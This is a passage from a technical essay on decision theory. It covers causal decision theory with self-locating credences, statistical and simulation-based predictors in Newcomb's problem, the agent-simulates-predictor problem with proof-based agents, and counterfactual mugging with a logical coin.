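which is also the slope of her ex ante utility, 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². It is zero at about p = 0.36 and p = 0.88. Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy and earns about 2.19. Cooperating 36% of the time is the worst, at about 1.68, but it passes the local test too, and so does always defecting, which earns 2.08. Always cooperating fails the test, because a single vote can't change a majority when the other two copies are sure to agree.

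Cooper and colleagues prove exactly when this kind of construction is possible. A predictor who sees N sampled actions can reproduce a dependence function if and only if it is a polynomial of degree at most N in the probabilities of the agent's actions, written without negative coefficients. (The twin's cubic qualifies once it is written in terms of p and 1 − p.)

Some simple functions don't qualify. Suppose a twin cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), so she always defects if your choice is certain and always cooperates if you toss a fair coin. N tosses of a fair coin will sometimes all come up "defect". A twin who had only those N samples couldn't distinguish you from someone who always defects, so she would have to defect, and she would no longer always cooperate with coin-tossers.

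### Approximate copies

In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If she plans to cooperate with probability p, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on both awakenings with that same probability, so her chance of cooperating on each is √(0.8p + 0.1). No finite number of copies gives this square root exactly, but Theodora could run N copies, find the fraction that cooperate and put that fraction into the formula in place of p. As N grows, her behaviour gets arbitrarily close to the right function for every p at once. The same method works for any continuous dependence function.

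The best policy in this version is always to cooperate. As N grows, each simulated Dorothea has less influence, but there are 2N of them, and together they contribute about 2.4 in favor of cooperating, which exceeds the real Dorothea's loss of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Once N is large enough, always cooperating is the only policy that passes the local test.

Whichever approximations one uses, some sequence of policies that pass the test converges on the ex ante optimal ones. This result is weaker than it may seem. Cooper and colleagues show that adding tiny ripples to the approximations can make almost any policy the limit of such a sequence.

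A CDT agent does not need a full approximation, because the local test depends only on the effects of small changes to the policy it expects to follow. The imagined copies only have to respond correctly to those changes, and such copies exist exactly when the dependence function is differentiable. The number of copies may vary with the policy.

Cooper and colleagues also give a version that dispenses with copies, which they call "generalised generalised thirding" (GGT). Suppose the agent's policy π shifts a small distance ε towards an action a. GGT describes the response of the dependent part of the world by a weight ρ and a rule τ:

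F(π) changes by ερ × (τ(a) − F(π)), plus terms that are negligible for small ε.

The dependent part moves towards τ(a), and ρ measures how fast. The agent's credence in being that part is proportional to ρ times the expected number of times it acts. If the agent is that part, it treats choosing a as having the effect of τ(a).

In the square-root story, ρ can be 0.8 for Dorothea, who acts once, and 2 for Theodora, who acts twice. Dorothea then has credence 0.8/4.8 = 1/6 that she is Dorothea and 5/6 that she is Theodora. If she is Dorothea, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is Theodora, it raises the chance of cooperation on both awakenings by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. The net advantage of cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates.

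With GGT credences, a CDT agent accepts a policy if and only if no small shift towards any action would raise ex ante utility, so it accepts every ex ante optimal policy. However, these credences are not unique. Another permissible choice gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3 in being herself, and she still cooperates. Such credences look more like the factors needed to turn an ex ante calculation into a causal one than like beliefs about where she is.

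### The poisoned wine

Even this freedom to choose weights doesn't help if the dependence function has a jump. Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who gives the agent a bottle of wine. The day before, the demon poisoned the wine if it predicted that the agent would drink with probability above zero. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100 and not drinking 0. An agent that drinks with probability p > 0 has an expected payoff of −100p, so the best policy is never to drink.

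A CDT agent can't settle on a policy of never drinking. If it expects never to drink, it is certain that the wine is safe, so drinking would gain it 1 if it is the real agent. If it is instead the demon's prediction, its act makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. Drinking is therefore the better act if the agent has any nonzero credence in being real.

The argument requires a theory of self-locating belief to meet only two conditions. First, if there is some chance that an exact copy of the agent exists, the agent must give some credence to being that copy and must think that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to do it. Second, the agent must give no credence to situations that its policy rules out, such as facing a poisoned bottle when it never drinks.

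With exact copies, a policy change of size ε alters two decisions in the same run with a probability of only order ε². Here, the chance of poison jumps from zero to one as soon as ε is positive, so the agent drinks poisoned wine with probability ε. A demon who relied on samples could not produce this jump. Suppose she ran one copy and poisoned the wine if it drank. The agent's expected utility would be p(1 − p) − 100p², and the best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202. With more copies the best probability would be smaller, but never zero, because any finite number of copies can fail to reveal a small enough probability of drinking. A demon could detect any positive probability by reading the agent's program and looking for any instruction that could lead to drinking.

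Cooper and colleagues also show that the agent and its copies must randomise independently. In one example, an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the predictor has put $3 in whichever box the agent's simulation did not take. If the simulation took neither, the predictor put the $3 in a box at random. An agent that chooses a box by tossing a coin independent of the simulation's makes 50 cents on average. If the two coins always land the same way, the agent can only lose by buying, and the best policy is to take neither box. But an agent that expects to take neither thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so it wants to buy one.

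### Prediction from statistics

So far the agent has had some reason to think it might be the prediction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps decide what to identify with based only on behavior, and so treat anything certain to act as it does as a copy of itself. This is less persuasive when the predictor has only a table of statistics. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) argues that an agent facing such a predictor should take both boxes.

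Neal's predictor sorts people into categories using traits such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have studied philosophy, and bases her predictions on the rate of one-boxing in each category. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% take one box. The predictor can be right 77% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers if she randomises some of her predictions. To find the rates, she would have to convince earlier participants, falsely, that they faced an established predictor. This would be expensive and unethical, but it would not require future technology.

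Neal also discusses an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who told 40 people that a program, which didn't actually exist, had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session. Of these people, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule based on the earlier answers that would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly, though they had fitted it to the same 40 people.

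Neal's argument for two-boxing begins with a case like that of the kitten and the parasite, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case. Neal then describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people one-box and nobody's if most two-box. You know that 80% of people choose the same way, but you have no idea which way. If you are typical, your choice is good evidence about the majority, so EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Yet everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer.

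An evidentialist can object that this compares people within one population, when your choice is evidence about which population you are in. People in one-boxing populations are richer. Neal attributes this to causes you share with the people around you, such as education or ancestry. Your choice is evidence of those causes but doesn't change them, just as smoking is evidence of the lesion but doesn't cause it. In the ordinary problem there are more categories and you may not know your own, but Neal thinks the same reasoning applies.

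The philosopher John Pollock made a related argument about a gene that inclines people to take one box or both and lets the predictor foresee their choice. If a test showed which variant you had, you would take both boxes whatever the result, so you should take both without the test. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies, in a passage Neal quotes, that you face different problems before and after the test, because your act is evidence of what is in the box before it but not afterwards. Anyone who assumes that this difference can't matter unless you also learn something about causes is already assuming that EDT is wrong.

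I think that answers the charge of inconsistency, but it has a drawback. Against a 90% predictor, an EDT agent who skips the test expects $900,000. If the variants are equally common, and agreeing to be tested is not a sign of either, the same agent expects only $501,000 after a free test, because it will then take both boxes. It should therefore refuse the free test.

Neal's view is hard to combine with GGT. Cooper and colleagues leave open how the dependence arises, and their dependence functions describe the agent's beliefs about it. A person who expects a statistical predictor to be right 75% of the time can write F(p) = ¼ + ½p, just as if there were a coin and a copy, and CDT with GGT then takes one box. The definition doesn't exclude the smoking lesion either. If a person's policy on smoking is evidence about whether they have the lesion, the same method would have them treat the lesion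 as something they might be, and could advise them not to smoke. A causal decision theorist will want an account of which dependences count, and F doesn't provide one.

### Prediction by simulated thought

Neal thinks that a predictor with near-perfect accuracy, say 99.99%, would have to simulate people's thoughts and the room around them in detail, because some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. The LessWrong post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* gives much the same reason as Aaronson, that you could base your choice on any process in your head that the predictor couldn't foresee. Both arguments depend on how people decide, since a predictor could do very well without simulating anyone if few people wavered or tried to be unpredictable.

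If a simulation that detailed is conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Neal argued in 2006, a year after Aaronson's post, that you should then take one box. The new paper adds that if you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, CDT favours one-boxing by $499,500, the same margin as with an exact copy, however often the two choose differently. This is because the predictor fills the box according to the simulation's choice, whatever the real person then chooses. In the comments on the LessWrong post, Neal says this sort of ignorance is not so unusual, since you might know that you are descended from someone famous without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

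According to Neal, a predictor whose simulations are somewhat unreliable might run several of them, and choosing at random may then be best. Suppose she runs 101 simulations, each of which departs from your intended choice 10% of the time, and puts $1,000,000 in one box if most of them take only that box. If you always take only that box, you will almost certainly get the $1,000,000. If you take both boxes 20% of the time, 74% of the simulations will still take one box on average. The chance that most of them take both is about one in eight million, so on average you lose about 13 cents from the first box and gain $200 from the other.

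CDT doesn't guarantee that you will adopt this policy. If you expect to take both boxes every time, about 90% of the simulations will do so too, and the chance that one more vote would change the result is negligible. Taking both boxes then looks right whether you are real or simulated, and you will nearly always leave with $1,000. Neal concludes that CDT gives the correct answer in every version of Newcomb's problem, but in this version CDT also allows the very bad answer of always taking both boxes.

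As with an exact copy, the argument requires the simulated person to care about what the real one earns, and *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that it may fail on this point. Neal doubts that a simulation could coherently be indifferent, because you change from minute to minute, and if you cared only about your present self, you would have no reason to care about your own future.

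That comparison seems weak to me. My future self will remember being me and will live with what I decide, whereas the predictor will presumably switch off the simulation soon after it chooses. If anything, a simulated person who wanted to keep living would have a reason to delay choosing.

The less accurate the predictor, the more a simulated agent must care about the real person for the argument to work. In the model with the coin, an SIA agent facing a 75% accurate predictor takes one box if its simulated self would value each of the real person's dollars at more than a fifth of a cent. This threshold rises to five cents at 51% accuracy and fifty cents at 50.1%.

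## When the agent can simulate the predictor

Gary Drescher posed the agent simulates predictor (ASP) problem in April 2010 on a mailing list about decision theory. He had distilled it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others were already discussing. ASP has the same boxes and payoffs as Newcomb's problem, but the predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision-making and computing power instead of simulating the agent. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor fully.

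Suppose the agent simulates the predictor and finds that the opaque box is full. The output of a fixed program is a mathematical fact, and the agent now knows it, so its M(f, E) gives probability one to histories with a full box for every policy f. One-boxing scores $1,000,000 and two-boxing scores $1,001,000. If the agent finds that the box is empty, the scores are $0 and $1,000. It takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can follow this argument without running the agent, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent runs the predictor, learns that the predictor expects two-boxing, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000.

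An agent too slow to run the predictor could get $1,000,000. It has no computed answer to put into M, so it can let the prediction vary with the policy, as in the ordinary problem. The extra computing power therefore costs the faster agent $999,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) would not help, because conditioning cannot change a probability of one.

The predictor can foresee the choice while the agent treats the prediction as fixed, although some readers have suspected a contradiction here. The predictor and the agent are right about each other, and two-boxing does pay more than one-boxing given what is in the box.

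In *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, listed ASP as an open problem. He thought that a human like himself could win, presumably by taking one box without working out the prediction. The versions of UDT that he and others had formalised could not, because they had "no concept of 'stop thinking'".

### Agents and predictors that search for proofs

In May 2011 Slepnev turned the story into a mathematical model. His agent is proof-based. It searches every proof up to some length for statements of the form "if I do this, I get that", and takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. It can search only much shorter proofs, but it has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent.

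The predictor can then prove that the agent takes both boxes. Let X be the amount in the opaque box. The agent has time to write out the predictor's whole run, so it will find proofs that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + $1,000. It would take one box only if it also found a proof that one-boxing pays at least X + $1,000. Since one-boxing can't pay two different amounts, these proofs together would show that the agent does not one-box. But the agent would then one-box, and writing out its own run would prove that it does. Its proof system would therefore be inconsistent, which the axiom rules out, so the agent takes both boxes. This argument is short no matter how long the agent's search is, and the predictor finds it.

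In 2015 Patrick LaVictoire gave two models in which one party has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. The weaker axioms are Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers. The stronger axioms are ZFC, the standard theory of sets, which can prove that PA is sound (everything PA proves about numbers is true).

Both models use the same lemma. Take a program B that outputs 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that B halts within a certain number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that

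B = 1 if and only if PA proves that B = 1.

ZFC proves that PA is sound, so ZFC also proves that if PA proves B = 1, then B = 1. Conversely, if B outputs 1, then PA proves that B = 1, because the steps of B's run can be written out as a proof. That proof may be enormous, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists.

A is the agent's output, P is the predictor's output, and U is the agent's payoff. For both outputs, 1 stands for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing.

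**Arithmetic predictor, set-theory agent.** The predictor searches through proofs in PA, including proofs long enough to write out everything the agent does. It fills the box if it proves A = 1 and leaves it empty otherwise. The agent searches through much shorter proofs in ZFC. It looks first for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action from the first proof it finds, or takes both boxes if it finds none.

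1. By the lemma, applied to the agent, ZFC proves that A = 1 exactly when PA proves A = 1, which is exactly when the predictor fills the box.
2. ZFC therefore proves "if A = 1 then U = $1,000,000" and "if A = 2 then U = $1,000".
3. The agent finds no proof that an action pays $1,001,000. Combined with step 2, such a proof would show that the agent doesn't take the action, and the agent would then take it. ZFC would be inconsistent.
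4. For the same reason the agent finds no proof that two-boxing pays $1,000,000. It does find the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and takes one box.
5. PA can write out this run, so the predictor proves A = 1 and fills the box.

Here the predictor simulates the agent. The agent relies on the general fact that a search of this kind will correctly predict its choice, and never runs the predictor itself.

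**Set-theory predictor, arithmetic agent.** This case swaps the proof systems and the computing power. The predictor searches through short proofs in ZFC, and the agent searches through PA proofs long enough to contain the predictor's entire computation. The rules for filling the box and choosing an action stay the same.

1. By the lemma, applied to the predictor, ZFC proves that P = 1 exactly when PA proves P = 1.
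2. If P = 1, PA proves that the box is full, so the agent finds a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. It can't find one that one-boxing pays that much, because PA also proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. It takes both boxes.
3. If P = 2, PA proves that the box is empty. The agent finds no proof of either of the two larger payoffs, but it does find one that two-boxing pays $1,000. It takes both boxes.
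4. ZFC can go through steps 1 to 3 without knowing what P is, so it has a short proof that A = 2. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

Here the agent does simulate the predictor, and the result is much the same as in Slepnev's model. (*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second Level Oracles* obtains both results again with a system equivalent to arithmetic plus a halting oracle in place of set theory.)

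PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the arithmetic agent has no reason to believe that the predictor's proofs are true. Slepnev's agent is in the same position. One could object that the arithmetic agent is therefore right to take both boxes, but its lack of trust doesn't explain all of its conclusions. It proves that one-boxing would pay $0 and fails to prove that one-boxing would pay $1,000,000. An agent with no idea whether the predictor is reliable should be unable to prove either.

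We also cannot remove the objection by giving the agent an axiom that the predictor's system is consistent. The predictor's system already proves that the agent's is consistent, and two systems that prove each other consistent are both inconsistent. If the agent's system contained a contradiction, the predictor's system could verify it, and since it also proves that there is none, it would be inconsistent too. The agent's system can prove this implication. With the new axiom, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do.

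### Why the Cartesian analysis breaks

The earlier analysis counted the simulation as a state in which the agent acts, but ASP has no such state because the predictor only proves a statement about the agent's program. The set-theory predictor proves that any agent searching in this way will take both boxes, whatever the prediction, and it does so without following the agent's search.

Cooper and colleagues do not need a literal copy of the agent, because their credences require only a dependence function F(p), where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. An agent that has not yet worked out the prediction might use F(p) = p, and would then take one box. After working it out, the agent believes that F is constant, so a small change in its policy would not change the value of F. The agent therefore either has no credence in being the prediction or thinks that its act as the prediction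 would have no effect. Either way, it takes two boxes.

Declining to update, as a UDT agent does after a coin toss, doesn't help either, because an ordinary prior already gives every theorem a probability of one. If the predictor's program outputs "two-boxing", the prior gave the full box zero probability from the start. An agent using the self-indication assumption (SIA) then has only one state to weight, a real room with an empty box, where taking both boxes gains $1,000. An agent that sees the million in a transparent box may still be in the simulation, but one that has proved the box is empty has no such doubt.

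We could instead treat the prediction as something the agent observes, as if running the predictor made the opaque box transparent. A deterministic policy then specifies what to do on learning that the predictor predicted one-boxing and what to do on learning that it predicted two-boxing, so there are four such policies. To score them, we need to know what the agent will observe under each, but the problem description doesn't determine this for two of them.

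| Policy | Prediction | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Match the prediction | One-boxing with probability x | $1,000 + x × $999,000 |
| Do the opposite | One-boxing with probability y | y × $1,001,000 |

An agent that matches the prediction makes either prediction come true, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine x. An agent that does the opposite makes both predictions false, so no value of y is compatible with a predictor that is always right. In a Cartesian environment, what the agent sees can depend on what it has already done, but not on how it would have responded to seeing something else. Demski and Garrabrant describe embedded agents as having to optimise an environment that is "not of type 'function'", and this problem is an example because its rules don't give one definite result for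 each policy.

A predictor might also tell the agent its prediction. If the agent would do the opposite of whatever it was told, the predictor must either be inaccurate or keep its prediction to itself. If the agent would do whatever was predicted, the predictor could control it by choosing which self-fulfilling prediction to announce. In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem (ASP), the predictor announces nothing, but an agent that can run the predictor learns the prediction anyway.

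The values of x and y depend on how the predictor works. Suppose it searches for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and leaves the box empty if it finds none. Its proof system can show that if there is such a proof, the predictor will predict one-boxing, and a matching agent will then take one box. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. So if the predictor can search through long enough proofs, it finds one, and x = 1. Now suppose it searches for a proof of two-boxing and fills the box if it finds none. The same theorem gives x = 0. With an agent that does the opposite of what is predicted, neither search can succeed as long as the proof system is sound, because finding the proof would make its conclusion false. The predictor then uses its default, so y is 0 for the predictor that leaves the box empty and 1 for the predictor that fills it.

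Doing the opposite of the prediction beats always one-boxing only if y × $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, so y must be above 1000/1001, or about 0.999. A predictor that fills the box whenever it can't decide meets this condition, and an agent that does the opposite gets $1,001,000. If the predictor leaves the box empty when it can't decide, no policy does better than always one-boxing, though matching the prediction does equally well when x = 1.

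The table doesn't solve ASP, because the agent needs a reason to draw it up this way. An agent that has already proved the box is empty could enter "two-boxing" as the prediction in all four rows. One-boxing would then pay $0 and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent would again prefer to two-box. The first row assumes that a fixed program would have had a different output if the agent's policy had been different. The agent can't get that assumption from observation or ordinary probability theory.

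In the comments under *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a reader asked why UDT wouldn't one-box even after seeing that the box was empty, just as it follows other policies that look harmful once the agent knows the facts. Slepnev replied that existing versions of UDT would find no proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to predict one-boxing. Such a proof would have to rely on the agent using only a small part of its computing power, and the agent doesn't know that it will.

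### Deciding before the prediction is known

The same reader suggested that the agent could choose not to work out the prediction. Slepnev agreed that this would solve the individual problem, but wanted a general theory that would do it automatically.

In 2012 he examined a simpler case, the limited predictor problem, which shows how hard that is. Here the predictor simulates the agent, but for only N steps. If the agent hasn't decided by then, the predictor assumes it will take both boxes. A program that immediately outputs "one box" gets the million. A general-purpose agent has to discover that answering quickly earns more, and that may take it more than N steps.

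Suppose N is a large number with no pattern. Writing it down takes about log₂ N bits. The predictor's program has to contain N, and any proof about the payoffs has to quote that program, so the proof is longer than log₂ N bits. There are about N strings of that length, so an agent that tries them one after another will take more than N steps to reach the proof, which is too late.

The agent does better if N is huge but easy to describe, such as a number written as a stack of powers of ten, because the proof can then be short. Slepnev described an agent that tracks how long it has been running and can use that time in its proofs. It takes one box as long as N is large enough compared with the length of the proof it needs. For one natural choice of search, three stacked exponentials are enough. This agent chooses its running time along with its action, which it can do because answering earlier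 never hurts in this problem.

Vladimir Nesov proposed a different approach to ASP itself in March 2012. He called it the diagonal step, after the argument that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will halt, and then does the opposite.

Nesov first used the idea to prevent an agent from foreseeing its own decision. A proof-based agent that has proved it will take both boxes can also prove "if I take one box, I get $0", or the same statement with any other amount, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true. To avoid this, the agent searches for proofs about its own action for a fixed number of steps, and if it proves that it will do something, it does something else. If its proof system is sound, it will never find such a proof,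 because the proved statement would be false, so it can't learn its decision during those steps.

If the fixed number of steps is large enough, the rule also excludes the misleading "if" statements. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 without knowing what it will do. If it also proved that one-boxing pays $0, it could combine the two proofs to show that it won't one-box. The combined proof would be only slightly longer than the two together, so a search covering proofs of that length would have found it, and the rule would have applied.

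For ASP, Nesov assumed that the predictor predicts one-boxing only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent spends M steps looking for a proof that the predictor will predict one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it finds one. If it found one, the predictor would have proved that the agent takes one box, but the agent would take two, so the predictor would have proved something false. So if both proof systems are sound, the agent can't prove within M steps that the predictor will predict one-boxing. It may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will predict that, which is all it needs to choose. Nesov hoped that an agent limited in this way might also be simple enough for the weak predictor to understand.

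A commenter on the proposal couldn't see how it would work, and reported that Slepnev couldn't either. If the predictor predicts one-boxing, writing out its run proves this, and an agent that goes through all proofs of that length will find the proof. The diagonal step could prevent that only by making the predictor predict something else. Nesov replied that M is tiny compared with what the agent could do, and that the agent finds the "if" statement it needs and decides before it could have run the predictor.

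The reply is consistent, but it relies mostly on the agent stopping early. Let R be the number of steps the agent needs to prove what the predictor does by running it. If M is at least R, the agent would discover any prediction of one-boxing and respond by taking both boxes. A sound predictor therefore never predicts one-boxing, and the opaque box stays empty. If M is less than R, the agent can get the million only if it decides before step R. The diagonal step can protect a short search from misleading proofs, but it gives an agent with time for a longer search no reason to stop early. Proposals to choose a policy before doing much mathematics build that limit into the agent's design.

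The agent could still run the predictor and take one box regardless of the result, as a logically updateless agent would. But the predictor would have to find a short proof that the agent will do so. If the agent spends an hour on calculations that look as if they might affect its choice, a predictor with one second might not find such a proof, even if the agent always takes one box. In a much later comment under *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Nesov says he prefers a version of ASP in which the agent may simulate the predictor but doesn't have to do so or use what it learns.

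### Whether the problem is fair

No way of deciding can do well in every problem, because someone can always invent a problem that penalises it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a world that rewards only agents who choose the alphabetically first option. They consider a problem fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, including what it would decide in other situations, and not on how it reaches the decision. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, since the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. Leong (2019), in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, asked whether ASP is fair too. The predictor in ASP can follow only algorithms below a certain level of complexity, so two agents that would both take one box can receive different payoffs.

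Nesov had made a more radical objection in 2010, in the comments under Slepnev's list. He compared the predictor in ASP to a rock, because it doesn't depend on the agent's decision. In his view, the agent loses only because whoever wrote the problem argued for a rock with "two-boxing" written on it. He thought ASP suffered from what his *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) calls explicit dependence bias. The example there is Newcomb's problem written as a program that takes the agent's action as a labelled input and calculates the prediction elsewhere in the code. The payoff depends on both, but readers tend to consider only the input because it is labelled. Nesov's remedy is to replace the input with the agent's own program, so that nothing is labelled, and then work out which parts of the result depend on the agent.

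Nesov thinks ASP describes a dependence that doesn't exist. People compare what a UDT agent gets with what a human gets and conclude that UDT costs money. Nesov regards these as separate problems, one with an empty box and the other with a full one, and thinks nothing follows from listing them side by side according to who is choosing.

Drescher answered that the prediction is independent of the decision only in UDT's sense of dependence, and that the question was whether this is the right sense for making decisions. Dai took up the point 13 years later, writing that the predictor differs from a rock because it reasons about the agent. It reasons that the agent is not updateless about logical facts, can simulate the predictor, and will then prefer two boxes whatever the prediction. Dai considered the problem still open.

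The two kinds of predictor behave differently if the agent is changed. If a one-line program that always takes one box replaces the UDT agent, a predictor that searches for proofs will fill the opaque box. A one-line predictor that always outputs "two-boxing" will leave it empty, even if its programmer has added a note claiming that the output is based on knowledge of what the agent will do. Dai is right that ASP is about the first kind. Nesov can still reply that an agent can't replace itself in the middle of the problem. But he accepts that choosing which AI to build is a genuine decision, and whoever builds an agent for ASP will earn $999,000 more with one that predictably takes one box. An agent that can rewrite its own program before the predictor reads it will earn the same amount more by becoming such an agent. Even if the UDT agent is right to take both boxes once the opaque box is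 empty, it had good reason to become a different agent beforehand.

ASP also resembles some bargaining problems. In what Slepnev calls the stupid winner paradox, two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums total more than $10, both get nothing, and otherwise each gets what they wrote. Two superintelligences would presumably settle on $5 each. A human facing one of them can write $9, knowing that it will foresee this and that its best reply is $1. One person who answered Leong argued that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that ASP captures this kind of bargaining. Leong thought that this showed only that life can be unfair. More predictive power can hurt you when you deal with others, and in some games the other players have a reason to get rid of anyone who is too clever.

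Leong also suspected that a theory that did well in ASP would do badly elsewhere. The same respondent saw no reason for that, since one could combine two theories by first identifying the kind of problem and then applying the theory that suits it. That answer is fair if identifying the problem doesn't affect the agent's payoff. But in the limited predictor problem, doing so can lose the agent the million, and in ASP the predictor has to be able to follow the identification as well as the choice.

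Another participant had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT: one-player games, programs that can consult a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. ASP doesn't translate into any of them, and he had found no such class for ordinary programs that have to do their own computing. A further reply described a way to make ASP depend only on policy. The agent and a predictor that is a logical inductor go through a long series of ASPs. Both have more computing power in each round, so they can work out what happened in all the earlier ones. If the agent keeps to a policy, the predictor will eventually learn it from the earlier rounds, whatever the agent's source code. This makes repeated ASP a learning problem in which, unlike in a single ASP, an agent that takes one box now can affect later predictions.

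## Counterfactual mugging with a coin decided by mathematics

An agent that disregards its own calculation ends up richer in agent simulates predictor (ASP) but poorer in counterfactual mugging, where the benefit goes to a version of the agent that turns out not to exist. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega predicts whether you would have paid on tails, and gives you $10,000 if so. You learn all this only after the coin has landed tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing you do now can get you the $10,000.

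Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays. CDT and EDT agents refuse, because they know how the coin fell. Before the toss, they would have signed a contract to pay, but in Nesov's problem they learn of the game too late to do so.

The Cartesian analysis can handle this case if Omega predicts by running an exact copy of you. On heads, the copy sees what you see on tails. The real room and the simulation each have an SIA weight of ½. Paying loses $100 in the real room and gains $10,000 in the simulation. The weighted sum is again $4,950, so a CDT agent with SIA weights pays.

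One reader replied to Nesov by proposing another being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about a third. A UDT agent judges its policy by its prior, so it can't dismiss No-mega just because it has met Omega, as other readers did. It pays because its prior made Omega's game more likely than No-mega's.

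The structure also appears without a superhuman predictor. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But Bob reasons well about Alice, so if she is someone who shows low cards, he will infer that any hidden card is high. An Alice who shows only low cards loses $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average, while an Alice who never shows a card loses 25 cents every time. Never showing a card is the better policy, but when she holds a low card it costs her 25 cents in order to reduce what she would have lost with a high one.

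### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In this version, a distant digit of pi replaces the coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been even. Omega asks you for the money. You have time to compute the digit, and it is even.

Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues that it is hard to avoid paying. In its example, an AI must write a program to face this offer. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program can, and the AI receives whatever the program earns. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays if asked. Choosing "pay" is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and an AI that considers the two equally likely will take it. If the digit is even, the program then hands over the money despite having computed the digit and being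 as certain of the result as it is that 2 + 2 = 4. The AI would have refused if it had faced Omega itself and done the calculation first, so it would want its successor to decide differently from itself.

As in ASP, ordinary updatelessness does not remove the conflict. The agent needs a "logical prior" that still treats both parities as possible after it has learned which is correct. Slepnev points out in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) that the agent can't simply avoid the calculation. If someone offers it a straight bet in which it names the parity, wins $100 if right and loses $100 if wrong, it should obviously compute the digit first.

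| Agent | Mugging, valued before the calculation | Straight bet |
|---|---|---|
| Computes the digit and updates on it | $0 | $100 |
| Never uses the digit | $4,950 | $0 |
| Logically updateless | $4,950 | $100 |

A logically updateless agent uses its early probabilities, which give each parity a weight of one half, to choose a policy, and its later calculation of the digit to determine which branch of that policy to follow. For the bet, the best policy is to name whichever parity it finds, because this earns $100 whether the digit is odd or even. For the mugging, the best policy is to pay if it finds that the digit is even, because this policy loses $100 if the digit is even but gains $10,000 if it is odd. The agent can therefore pay while knowing the digit.

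Slepnev and Paul Christiano worked out one way to build such a prior. They gave weight to both arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and arithmetic plus "the digit is odd". One of these theories is inconsistent, but nobody can tell which without a long calculation. In each theory they imagined drawing valid proofs at random, with shorter proofs more likely, and keeping those that show what payoff follows if the agent runs a given program. The probability of a payoff is the share of these proofs that end in it. The agent then runs the program with the highest expected payoff. It chooses a program rather than an action because a program can compute the digit before it bets.

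An inconsistent theory can prove any payoff, so the method relies on the contradiction needing a long proof, which is rarely sampled. Someone must also decide how much weight to give each theory. This is easy with one digit and two theories, but a general agent would need weights for every mathematical statement it might face a bet on.

### Handing control to a later self

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) gives a more general reason for the difficulty. In the usual models, a UDT agent already knows all the mathematics it will ever know, so at the start it can work out the best response to every observation, and its later selves only have to look it up. If the agent learns mathematics over time, its later selves will be smarter than the one that sets the policy. The early self can't list all the calculations they might do, let alone the best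 response to each, so it has to leave behind a complicated program whose reasoning it can't follow.

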